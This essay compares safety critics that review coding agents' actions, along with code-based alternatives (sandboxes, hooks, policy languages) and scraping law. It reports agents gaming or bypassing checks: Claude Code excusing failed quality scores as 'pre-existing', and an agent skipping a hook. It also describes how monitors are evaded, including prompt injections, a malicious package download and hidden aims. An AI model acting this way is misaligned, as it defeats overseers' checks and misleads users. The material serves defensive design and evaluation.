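The March figures are for a critic that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By September the default was Claude Sonnet 5, though some sessions use another model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for Team plan customers. In August Anthropic made it the default on most individual and team plans, and in current versions all interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode.

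Anthropic has not repeated the March test on the new critic, but its August report includes, among other measurements, an experiment that placed a clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 coding sessions. Auto mode blocked 937 of these commands (89%), far more than the human testers did, but still missed 11%.

Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the critic, mainly by giving it more facts about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the critic again, including on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The critic caught about half of the withheld attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence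 that Anthropic did more than patch the weaknesses it knew about. Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not a miss rate for ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from the company Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of the critic's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models even with auto mode off. In Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's critic in place. The critic may account for only part of that reduction, since full access also removes the sandbox. OpenAI released a new version of its critic shortly before Anthropic published these numbers, so the current rate may be different.

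### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies mainly on a sandbox, in which the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without review. When the agent asks permission to do more, a feature called Auto-review sends the request to a critic instead of the user. Typical requests are to reach a blocked network address, edit a file outside the chosen folder or open a new website in the agent's browser.

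Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the critic reviewed the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the critic, users would have received 720 requests instead of three.

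OpenAI tested the critic on a sample of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved, and the critic approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% is closer to a false alarm rate, assuming the users were right to approve. The 99.1% does not measure accuracy, because a critic that approved everything would score 100%.

Dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so it used synthetic ones to measure how many the critic missed. The critic caught 90.3% of the overreaching actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection when the aim was to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when deletions and tampering were included. OpenAI says that the critic mostly allowed the additional cases because they were not serious, and that its researchers often agreed.

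The critic in these tests was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to low reasoning. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at noticing risk and understanding what the user wanted. In *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August for users who sign in with ChatGPT. The April figures may therefore come from a critic that many users no longer have.

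### Cursor's Auto-review

Cursor gives its feature the same name as OpenAI's, but its critic investigates more. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, explain that some actions cannot be judged from the command alone. Their example is `python script.py`, whose safety depends on the file. Cursor's critic can open the file, search the project and list its folders before it decides. In the price-collecting example, it could read `collect_prices.py` and find the forty addresses.

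The critic has to be quick because the agent waits for its answer. Cursor chose a small model, but found that models that reasoned less were not always faster. A model that had trouble understanding the policy or the action could take longer and still give a worse answer. A small model that reasoned enough to reach a clear decision worked better. The critic's central instruction is to be lenient when little is at stake and cautious when a mistake would be serious.

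To test the critic, Cursor started with about twelve hours of its own developers' sessions and removed duplicates of common actions, which left 6,122 labeled rows. The worst actions rarely occur in normal work, so Cursor added synthetic cases in which an agent might read secrets, change live data or follow instructions from an untrusted source. Cursor had to revise the test data whenever it changed the policy, because an action's correct label depends on the policy.

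Cursor also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the critic allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, the policy or the prompt was usually too vague, and Cursor tightened it. This test is useful because two opposite verdicts on the same action cannot both be right, so it can reveal errors without anyone knowing the correct verdict. But it cannot find errors that the critic makes every time.

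Cursor's critic blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent often finds another way after reading the critic's explanation, and Cursor interrupts the user in only about 7% of conversations in this mode. For comparison, Gomes and McPeak mention business customers who previously had about 40% of actions blocked. These numbers show that the critic interrupts people less, but not how much harm it prevents, because Gomes and McPeak don't report how often it misses harmful actions.

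The three products differ in most of the choices that affect their error rates:

| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review | Cursor's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox | Actions that neither a list of approved commands nor the sandbox covers |
| Results of earlier actions | Removed | Included where relevant | The critic can open project files itself |
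| False alarms or blocks | 0.4% of real actions | About 1% of reviewed actions blocked | About 4% of reviewed actions blocked |
| Misses | 17% of real overreach, 5.7% of synthetic leaks | 9.7% of synthetic overreach | Not published |

These figures don't show which critic is better. OpenAI's lower figure, 9.7%, comes from test cases it wrote, while Anthropic's 17% comes from real ones it collected. Anthropic's critic missed real overreaching actions three times as often as synthetic leaks. The shares of blocked actions are also hard to compare, because a company that sends only the riskiest actions to its critic should expect it to block a larger share of them.

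### Whether separation is what helps

None of these companies has published a test that compares its separate critic with self-critique on the same actions. Their figures show that separate critics catch many violations, but not that self-critique would catch fewer. Anthropic's comparison of different inputs is the closest evidence. It supports removing the actor's explanations, but the same test also removed action results, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

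*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial comparison from ordinary software work. Zou and colleagues measured how many of 500 programming tasks an agent solved, not whether it broke rules. Without any checking, an agent running on the model MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.47%. When the agent proposed three actions at every step and the same model chose among them, it solved 75.27%, at more than three times the cost. Zou and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to score each proposed action and ask for alternatives only when the score was low, which happened at 3.43% of steps. The agent then solved 77.20%, and the cost rose by only 9%.

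Choosing the right moments to check seems to have mattered at least as much as which model did the checking. The agent solved 76.40% of the tasks when a small separate model chose among three actions at every step, but the same arrangement brought no gain with a different actor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In an early trial, MiniMax-M2.7 reached 76.6% by checking its own proposals only at the closing steps of a task. The differences are also small, given that repeated runs of the same arrangement typically varied by about a percentage point.

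All three commercial designs already focus on a minority of actions. The main reasons for also using a separate model are therefore the argument about training pressure, the ease of testing and the protection from planted text. The last two are advantages even if the critic is no better a judge than the actor.

### Limits that the makers state

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents its critic as a guarantee. Anthropic warns that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety", and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI describes Auto-review as an improvement on the usual way of working, not a deterministic security guarantee (one that gives the same protection every time). Testers at OpenAI and Apollo Research have misled these critics into approving actions they should have stopped.

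A critic also cannot stop an action it never reviews. In the snapshot from OpenAI, 92.8% of actions ran inside the sandbox without review. Skipping review is reasonable if the sandbox contains nothing of value, but it usually contains the project the agent is working on, and the agent can damage those files without triggering a review. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could keep its harmful actions within the sandbox or make a request that looks harmless.

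Anthropic describes its critic and the monitoring of an actor's written reasoning as complementary. The critic can catch a proposed action that breaks a rule even if the model conceals its reasoning. Monitoring the reasoning may reveal the purpose behind actions that look innocent, and auto mode's critic never receives that reasoning. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI likewise treats review as one of several layers, alongside sandboxing, separate identities for agents and records of what they do.

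The critic can also lose track of a limit the user has set. It should enforce "don't push until I review" until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent decides that the review has happened. But Claude Code does not store the limit as a rule, so it can disappear when the program summarises the conversation. For a limit that has to last, Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule. Claude Code enforces deny rules before the critic receives the action, and neither the critic nor the user's later messages can override them.

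## The view that rules should be enforced by ordinary code

Claude Code enforces its deny rules with ordinary code rather than a model. The code compares each proposed command with a list and refuses any match. Some developers and researchers would enforce most rules this way and use a model's judgement only for rules that code cannot express.

### The case for code

Code always gives the same answer to the same input, whereas a model may not, which is why Cursor ran its test cases repeatedly. A program that compares a web address with a list reads only the address, so neither a planted instruction nor a plausible explanation from the actor can change the result. It also cannot read too much into what the user said, which Anthropic found was the mistake behind most of its critic's misses.

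Simon Willison is a prominent supporter of this view. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, Willison was unconvinced by AI-based defences against prompt injection, calling them "non-deterministic by nature", and wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections. In August Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but described an attack that it might not stop. In this attack, the instructions for a software package tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but it runs a malicious package that sends out all the data it can find. Willison's preferred defence is to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

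In *GenAI-based development platform* (2026), software architect Chris Richardson makes a similar argument about code quality. He argues that coding agents do not follow instructions consistently, so they need deterministic limits around them.

A program that always gives the same answer can be wrong every time, so the argument depends on someone writing the right rule and enforcing it in the right place.

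### Sandboxes

A sandbox is the strictest of these controls because it limits what a program can reach, whatever the program is for. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces the limits, and Anthropic explains that they also cover any script or program that a command starts. For example, a check on the command `python collect_prices.py` can examine only the file name, but the sandbox enforces its limits when the script tries to change a file or connect to a website.

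According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands can by default change files only in the current working folder, but can read almost the whole computer. This default would not stop an agent from finding an access token elsewhere on the machine, as the agent at PocketOS did. Network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections and lets commands reach only approved domains. A request for a new domain prompts the user, unless the organisation has chosen to block unlisted domains outright. Blocking them is much safer, because users approve almost every prompt.

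This sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's built-in tools, hooks or connections to outside services. To cover those too, Anthropic recommends running the whole program inside a sandbox or container.

In *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) also recommends limiting the agent's credentials. For one experiment, Willison created a separate organisation at the hosting company Fly.io, gave it a $5 budget and issued a key that worked only there, so a mistake could cost no more than $5. The sandbox servers that Willison described in November 2026 go further, because they let an agent make authenticated requests without holding the credentials.

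### Lists and hooks

An allow list permits only the actions on it, while a deny list permits everything except the actions on it. Allow lists are stricter. If someone forgets an entry on an allow list, the agent gets stuck and the user notices, but a missing entry on a deny list lets a harmful action through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

A hook can apply more complicated conditions because it runs the developer's own code before an action. In Anthropic's example of blocking destructive deletions, a filter selects shell commands that use `rm`, which deletes files. A short script then returns "deny" if the command contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and all its contents without asking. The script looks for that exact text, so it would not block `rm -fr`, which does the same thing.

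Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* recommends hooks for things that must always happen, as distinct from decisions that require judgement. Richardson's experience illustrates both. Claude Code had a checklist to complete before committing any change to the project's history. One item required a perfect score from CodeScene, a tool that rates code quality, but Claude Code often tried to justify a lower score, for example by claiming that the problems were "pre-existing". Richardson then added a hook that runs most of the checks itself and rejects the commit if any fails. Richardson left the search for unused code out of the hook because someone has to interpret its results.

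An agent may also find a way to skip a hook, just as one agent in Anthropic's incident log skipped a preliminary check. Richardson therefore repeats many of the checks on GitHub's servers, where they run even if the agent bypasses the hook.

### Policy languages

Rules spread over many scripts are hard to read and compare, so researchers have designed languages for writing them in a common form. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action or have the model reconsider.

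Wang and colleagues tested their rules on 750 risky programming requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the other 89, 58 were in two categories where the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91%. After inspecting the flagged programs, the researchers judged about one in six harmless and therefore wrongly flagged. Checking the rules' conditions took about 3 milliseconds, in runs that lasted 25 seconds on average. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test is weak evidence that the rules would catch dangers nobody foresaw.

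*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that allow or forbid an action according to its arguments. A rule might allow chat messages only to Alice. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any action that no rule allows.

Shi and colleagues point out that a policy loose enough for every task is too broad to stop attacks, while a policy for one task is too narrow for the others. In Progent, a model therefore writes a new policy for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list emailed by Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's work chat, so the model proposes to allow reading emails and posting messages. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole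 inbox to a stranger, which might fool the model into proposing to allow that too.

To prevent this, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, to compare the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of actions that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval if it would allow anything that the old policy blocked. Planted text therefore cannot widen the agent's permissions unless a person or an automatic setting approves the change.

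On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection in simulated office, banking and travel tasks, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without making the agent less useful. Progent approved every proposed policy change automatically in this test, so the result is evidence that models can write good policies, but not that the solver helps. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval. Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted actions.

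### The approved-domain list

For the forty shops, a user or company could keep a list of approved domains, each with a dated record of its terms. Someone reads each shop's terms and robots.txt before the work starts and writes down the result. Three invented entries might look like this:

| Domain | Terms last read | Automated collection | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| shop-a.example | 2 November 2026 | Permitted | One request every ten seconds |
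| shop-b.example | 2 November 2026 | Prohibited | – |
| shop-c.example | 14 March 2026 | Permitted | Personal use only |

A rule in the style of AgentSpec could then enforce the list:

```
rule approved_shops
  when   a program requests a page from a website
  check  the list does not mark the domain "permitted"
         or the terms were last read over 90 days ago
  then   block the request and report the reason
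```

In early December 2026, this rule would allow requests to the first shop and block requests to the second because its terms prohibit collection. It would also block requests to the third until someone rereads its terms, which may have changed since March.

A proxy that enforces the rule refuses any connection to an unlisted site. This would happen if the file of addresses contained a forty-first shop that nobody had reviewed, or if a shop's page redirected the script to a partner's site. The rule also covers the product pages that the agent opens before it writes the script, provided that the agent's browsing tool also uses the proxy. Because the proxy checks each connection separately, a script that can handle refusals will still collect prices from the permitted shops. If shops prohibit scraping as often as the sites that Imperial and colleagues studied, about six of the shops would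 be permitted.

The rule does not block a script that uses a permitted page for a forbidden purpose. Once someone has renewed the third shop's record, the script can collect its prices for a personal shopping list or for a company's commercial database. The terms allow only the personal use, but the web requests are identical, so no code can tell the two uses apart from the requests alone. The purpose may be in the conversation, where a model could look for it. The rule also treats each site as a whole, although robots.txt may close only some of its pages. More code could fix that by comparing full addresses, and could enforce the ten-second delay too.

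### TellOnce

Two recent systems combine code with models. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns users' corrections into lasting rules for coding agents. A model first decides whether a correction should last. TellOnce stores "in this project, do not add new dependencies" as a rule for the project, but does not store "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" because it applies to one task.

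TellOnce then selects a way to enforce the rule. If the rule is simple, applies everywhere and has no exceptions, TellOnce writes a program to check it. If the rule needs interpretation, TellOnce prepares instructions for a model to check it. If the rule is clear but no reliable check is possible, TellOnce shows it to the agent only as guidance. If the meaning is unclear, TellOnce leaves the rule inactive and does not show it to the agent.

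Program checks have a small role here. In the current version, they can require certain fields in a structured reply, enforce a word limit or compare one field with a fixed value. A model checks any rule about a single project, even if code could test it.

Before TellOnce uses a check, it generates three to nine test cases. Some comply with the rule, some break it, and at least one falls outside it. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. If its labels match those answers, TellOnce runs the check on every case, and the check must get all of them right. A failed check gets up to three rounds of revision. This procedure should catch a check that tests something easier than the rule. In the experiments, however, GPT-6 Luna both wrote and reviewed the checks, so it could misread a rule the same way both times.

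A check can run before an action, after the agent produces a file, or before it delivers its answer. If the check finds a violation, TellOnce can block the action or ask for a revision. If evidence is missing, the check returns "unknown" and the action goes ahead.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system with simulated users, who corrected the agent during a set of learning tasks. They then froze the rules and gave the agent new tasks without corrections. ClawArena involves files and information that change as the agent works, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning group travel. The table shows how often the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences. The best competing method was PGMem, a memory system.

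| Test and model | No memory | PGMem | Relevant rules as text | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
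| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

The last two columns use the same rules, so the difference between them shows what checking adds. Checking prevented violations in about 16 more of every 100 questions on ClawArena, but in fewer than three more on MemoryArena, where the written rules alone accounted for most of the reduction. Even with checks, the agents broke a preference in at least a third of ClawArena questions.

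Many rules cannot be checked at all. In a separate test of 31 rules, the available evidence was not enough to judge 19 of them, and TellOnce correctly declined to write checks for those. Eight of the other 12, or about a quarter of all the rules, received a check that passed all its test cases.

### JevAct

JevAct starts from a written policy instead of a user's corrections. In *Think Before You Act* (October 2026), which introduced the system, Claude Opus 4.6 compiles the policy in advance. For each action that changes records, the model writes yes-or-no questions, a logical rule that combines the answers, and a Python function that works out facts from the records.

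One policy in the tests allows an airline customer to cancel a booking if it was made within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class or insurance covers the reason. Code can calculate the hours since the booking and look up the ticket class. A model has to judge whether the customer asked to cancel or was only enquiring, and whether they confirmed the details. The logical rule requires at least one of the four grounds, together with the request, the confirmation and several other conditions.

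The judging model, Kev, returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only when the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. JevAct flags the action if the code finds a violation or the answers fail the logical rule. The actor then receives the reasons and can revise its proposal twice. After the second revision, JevAct runs whatever the actor proposes without checking it. This prevents endless loops, but it gives up the main advantage of code, because an actor that keeps proposing a flagged action will eventually have it run.

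Compiled checks also need testing. On airline tasks that the compiler had not seen, the first version of the code wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct actions. After the compiler reviewed a sample of flagged actions and repaired the code, the rate fell to 1.4%. The developers also dropped 17 of the 86 airline questions because they flagged actions too often.

An experiment on 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the actor and a single attempt at each, compared the parts of the system:

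| Check before each change to the records | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Every change sent back once, without judging it | 50% |
| Kev's questions only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Code and questions | 72% |

Code accounted for most of the gain, and the questions added only two tasks. The control in the second row shows that a chance to reconsider did not by itself help GPT-4.1. But with gpt-oss-120b as the actor, sending changes back at random helped as much as the full system.

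In the larger comparison, JevAct increased the share of telecom support tasks that agents completed in all three attempts by an average of 16.9 percentage points. All eight agents improved, but the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. On the airline tasks, four of six agents improved and two got worse.

Task completion only indirectly measures how well a check catches violations. A more direct test used 260 airline actions, 101 of them wrong. Kev's answers caught 32 of the wrong actions (a miss rate of 68%) and wrongly flagged two of the 159 correct ones (a false alarm rate of about 1%). A better model would help only up to a point, because the compiled questions covered the airline's policy, and 42 of the wrong actions broke no rule that the questions tested. Those actions were wrong because they did not match what the customer had asked for.

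The same division would suit the price script. Code would check each domain and the date of its record, and a model would answer a question such as "Has the user said that the prices are for personal use?" The check could still fail if nobody had written that question.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that rules take a lot of work to write and maintain. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this point about Progent, whose guarantees depend on its policies being correct and complete, though people can easily get them wrong. TellOnce has a related problem, since a model has to select the rules that apply to each task. The model found 93.3% of the relevant rules when the library held 47 rules, but only 80.0% when it held 497.

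A domain list does not have that second problem, because a program can compare an address with every entry. Models can also write some of the rules. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write the AgentSpec rules, those rules caught 87% of risky code. Some were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad. One was meant to stop a household robot from pouring liquids dangerously, but it banned all pouring, even to water a plant. So a person should review rules written by a model. Expiry dates also help, because a neglected record will expire and lead to a blocked request that someone will notice.

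Another objection is that practical rules, such as one approving all `python` commands, are often so broad that they permit almost anything. A rule that allows an agent to install a project's listed packages also allows it to install one that an attacker has taken over. Willison raised this problem when auto mode launched, citing an attack that morning on the software library LiteLLM.

Supporters of sandboxes can reply that the rule should limit what a script can reach, not which command starts it. In Willison's example of the malicious download, a sandbox would block the leak if the package tried to send the data to an unapproved domain, but not if it used an approved domain that accepted uploads from anyone. The list of approved domains therefore needs to be short, and secrets should stay out of the sandbox.

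The hardest objection to answer is that many terms need interpretation. Code cannot decide whether a price-comparison spreadsheet counts as "personal use", and even a lawyer might be unsure. But interpretation can happen before enforcement. A person can read a shop's terms once, with a model's help, and record a decision that code then applies to every request. If the terms are unclear, the person can record that the program should ask the user.

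Some rules depend on the purpose of a particular action, and even supporters of enforcement by code need a model or a person to apply those. They can still limit the damage from a bad judgement by running the code checks first, as Claude Code does with its deny rules.

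## Whether third-party terms can be turned into a yes-or-no check

A list of approved domains works only if someone can mark each shop "permitted" or "prohibited". This is often easy because the terms forbid automated collection outright. But a ban may not legally bind the person who runs the script, and a permission may cover only certain people or purposes. Whoever designs the critic has to decide whether it should check what the terms forbid or what the user may lawfully do.

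### The legal force of terms and robots.txt

Terms of service can bind a visitor as a contract. US courts generally ask whether the visitor had reasonable notice of the terms and did something that showed agreement. Someone who opened an account and ticked a box marked "I agree" has usually done enough. A link at the foot of a page is much weaker evidence of notice or agreement. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, declined to hold a customer to terms behind such a link, even though it appeared on every page.

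If the user has accounts with ten of the forty shops, the same ban on scraping might therefore bind the user at those ten but not at the others. An agent that clicks "I agree" to dismiss a pop-up may also have accepted the shop's terms for the user. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an automated program can form a contract for its user even if nobody reviewed what the program did. It is less clear whether an agent that only reads the terms has given the user notice of them.

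A robots.txt file is a technical request that a crawler can ignore. Under RFC 9309, the standard that defines these files, their rules are not a form of access authorisation. The file's legal weight varies. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's argument that OpenAI had bypassed a technical barrier by ignoring robots.txt, and compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. In the European Union, copyright holders can use machine-readable notices to reserve their works from text and data mining, so the same file may have more effect there.

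Scraping can break a contract without breaking computer-misuse law. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which covers access to a computer without authorisation. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit found in April 2022 that collecting public profiles probably did not violate the CFAA. Later that year, a lower court held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

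### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose agent, the Assistant, can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to use a label, called a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and the similar California statute.

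On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation. Customers had let the Assistant into their own accounts, but Chesney thought this did not help Perplexity because Amazon had refused permission.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges reasoned that accessing a computer means entering the system itself, and that the CFAA applies to persons. They wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Only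 the user's machine communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user, with the Assistant's help, had accessed Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity had not.

This reasoning probably also applies to a coding agent that runs on the user's computer, because the developer's servers send instructions while the user's machine contacts the shops. It might not apply to an agent that runs in the developer's cloud. Cooley notes that direct communication between a developer's servers and a website, or greater control by the developer, could still support a finding that the developer itself had access. The legal position of `python collect_prices.py` may therefore depend on where it runs, which the command does not show.

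The court did not decide any contract issues, but it noted in a footnote that Amazon could still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users". Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves users, since Amazon might bring contract or even computer-misuse claims against them.

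The ruling is also provisional. The judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to succeed on the evidence so far, and sent the case back to the lower court. Amazon petitioned for a rehearing on 18 August, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit accuses Anthropic of copying its users' posts with bots and training Claude on them. It sued in a California state court for breach of contract, among other claims. Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was really about copyright, which federal law governs. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court in an order entered on 30 March 2026.

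Thompson wrote that Anthropic and Reddit are "contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement", but this did not decide whether the agreement binds Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, explains that the order settled only which court should hear the case, and that the statement rests on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain".

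The order's distinction between contract and copyright may be its more lasting part. Thompson held that Reddit's claims went beyond copying because they concerned how and why the site was accessed, and privacy promises to users. If other courts agree, a company with a good fair-use defence under copyright law could still lose for breaking a website's terms. A check that tested only whether the material was free to copy would miss the breach of terms.

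Anthropic has repeated its copyright argument in the state court. Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, reports that the judge questioned the company intensively on 12 August but did not indicate how he would rule. Other judges may disagree about which claims copyright law displaces. Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2026) that a federal judge in New York dismissed Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims in its separate case against Perplexity and the search-data company SerpApi because copyright law displaced them. Reddit's suit against Anthropic includes both kinds of claim.

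### Why a verdict is hard

To decide whether the price script would put the user in breach, a critic would need at least five facts.

| Fact | Where the critic could find it |
|---|---|
| What the terms forbid today | The shop's website |
| Whether the user has agreed to the terms | The user's accounts and past dealings with the shop |
| What the prices are for | The conversation, if the user has explained |
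| Whether the user or employer has a licence | The employer's contracts |
| Whether the shop has objected directly | Letters and emails |

Only the first is on the website, and even that can take work to establish. Terms are long, and one site may have several sets. Before suing Perplexity, Amazon (2025) sent it a letter that refers to the separate conditions for Prime membership as well as to the use of agents in its store. A critic that relied on its training instead of the current page might also apply an old version of the terms.

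Terms often distinguish between activities that look alike in code. Anthropic's lawyer agreed with Judge Thompson that Reddit's user agreement allows bots onto the site but does not allow scraping. A critic given that agreement would still have to decide when a series of page visits becomes scraping. Imperial and colleagues counted a single automated fetch of a site's content as scraping, which is workable for a test, but a judge might not adopt that rule.

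The same request can be allowed or forbidden depending on whether the user's organisation has a licence. In 2024, for example, Reddit signed agreements that gave Google and OpenAI access to its content. An engineer at a licensed company might be allowed to run a script that would break the terms if someone without a licence ran it. A critic given only the public terms would wrongly flag that script. If the critic also relies on the engineer's statement that a licence exists, its answer depends on that statement being true. An organisation can reduce this problem by recording its licences in the approved-domain list.

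Even apparent signs of bad faith can be ambiguous. Scraping scripts often send a user-agent string copied from an ordinary browser, which a critic or a few lines of code can easily detect. When Perplexity did not identify its agent, Amazon treated this as disguise. But Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), points out that browsers, privacy tools and testing frameworks routinely operate without an identifying string. A copied browser string is a good reason to look more closely, but it does not prove a violation.

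For these reasons, a critic should check whether the current text prohibits automated collection for the user's stated purpose, rather than predict who would win a lawsuit. The answer would probably be yes or no for most of the forty shops. For the rest, the critic should be able to return "unclear" and leave the decision to the user.

This narrower check will sometimes be stricter than the law, because it will apply terms that no court would enforce against this user. That seems a reasonable default when the only loss is a few missing prices. It would be a worse default for journalists or researchers whose work depends on data that a company would prefer to hide, so they need a way to override it.

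### What the deployed critics can see

No critic now in use appears to be set up for this check. Auto mode's default rules do not cover website terms, OpenAI does not mention them in describing its critic, and Cursor tested for other dangers.

A company could add a rule such as "Never scrape a website whose terms prohibit it", but the critic in Claude Code would often be unable to apply it. Auto mode withholds the results of actions, so the critic would see that the actor opened a page called /terms, but not the page's contents. It might have learned in training that a famous site forbids scraping. For a small shop's site, it would have to guess, or block the script for lack of information. A note from the company's own code could supply the answer, but then that code or the note's author, not the critic, would have interpreted the terms.

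Codex's critic is better able to check third-party terms, because its record could include a terms page that the actor fetched. But it might never review the script if the user had already allowed network access.

Cursor's critic could find the forty addresses, but Gomes and McPeak describe it reading and searching project files, not visiting web pages. So it could read a shop's terms if the actor had saved them in the project, but perhaps not otherwise.

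These comparisons are inferences from the published designs. None of the three companies has reported testing a critic on website terms, and a critic might do better or worse than expected from its inputs. Giving the critic the text of the terms is also risky, because an outsider controls the page and could plant instructions in it. It would be safer to have a separate program fetch the page and a model that can take no other action extract the answer, so that the critic receives only "permitted", "prohibited" or "unclear".

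### Who should bear the duty

One answer is to make users responsible for following the terms of the sites they send an agent to. The user chooses the task, knows how the prices will be used and is usually the party to any contract with the shop. This fits the Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a tool. It also leaves people free to use software that a website's owner dislikes for commercial reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity in the appeal.

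Users may never see the sites their agents visit. Someone who asks for prices from forty shops will not read forty sets of terms, and may not know which shops the agent chose. Goldman worries that people could accidentally incur serious legal liability if they had to research their permission to visit every service. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could have exposed ordinary users to criminal prosecution for using an agent.

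The other answer places the duty on the developer, who can build a check once for millions of users and controls how the agent behaves when a site refuses it. In its petition, Amazon argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the harm agents may cause, so they should be able to set the conditions for access. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the petition. It argued that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

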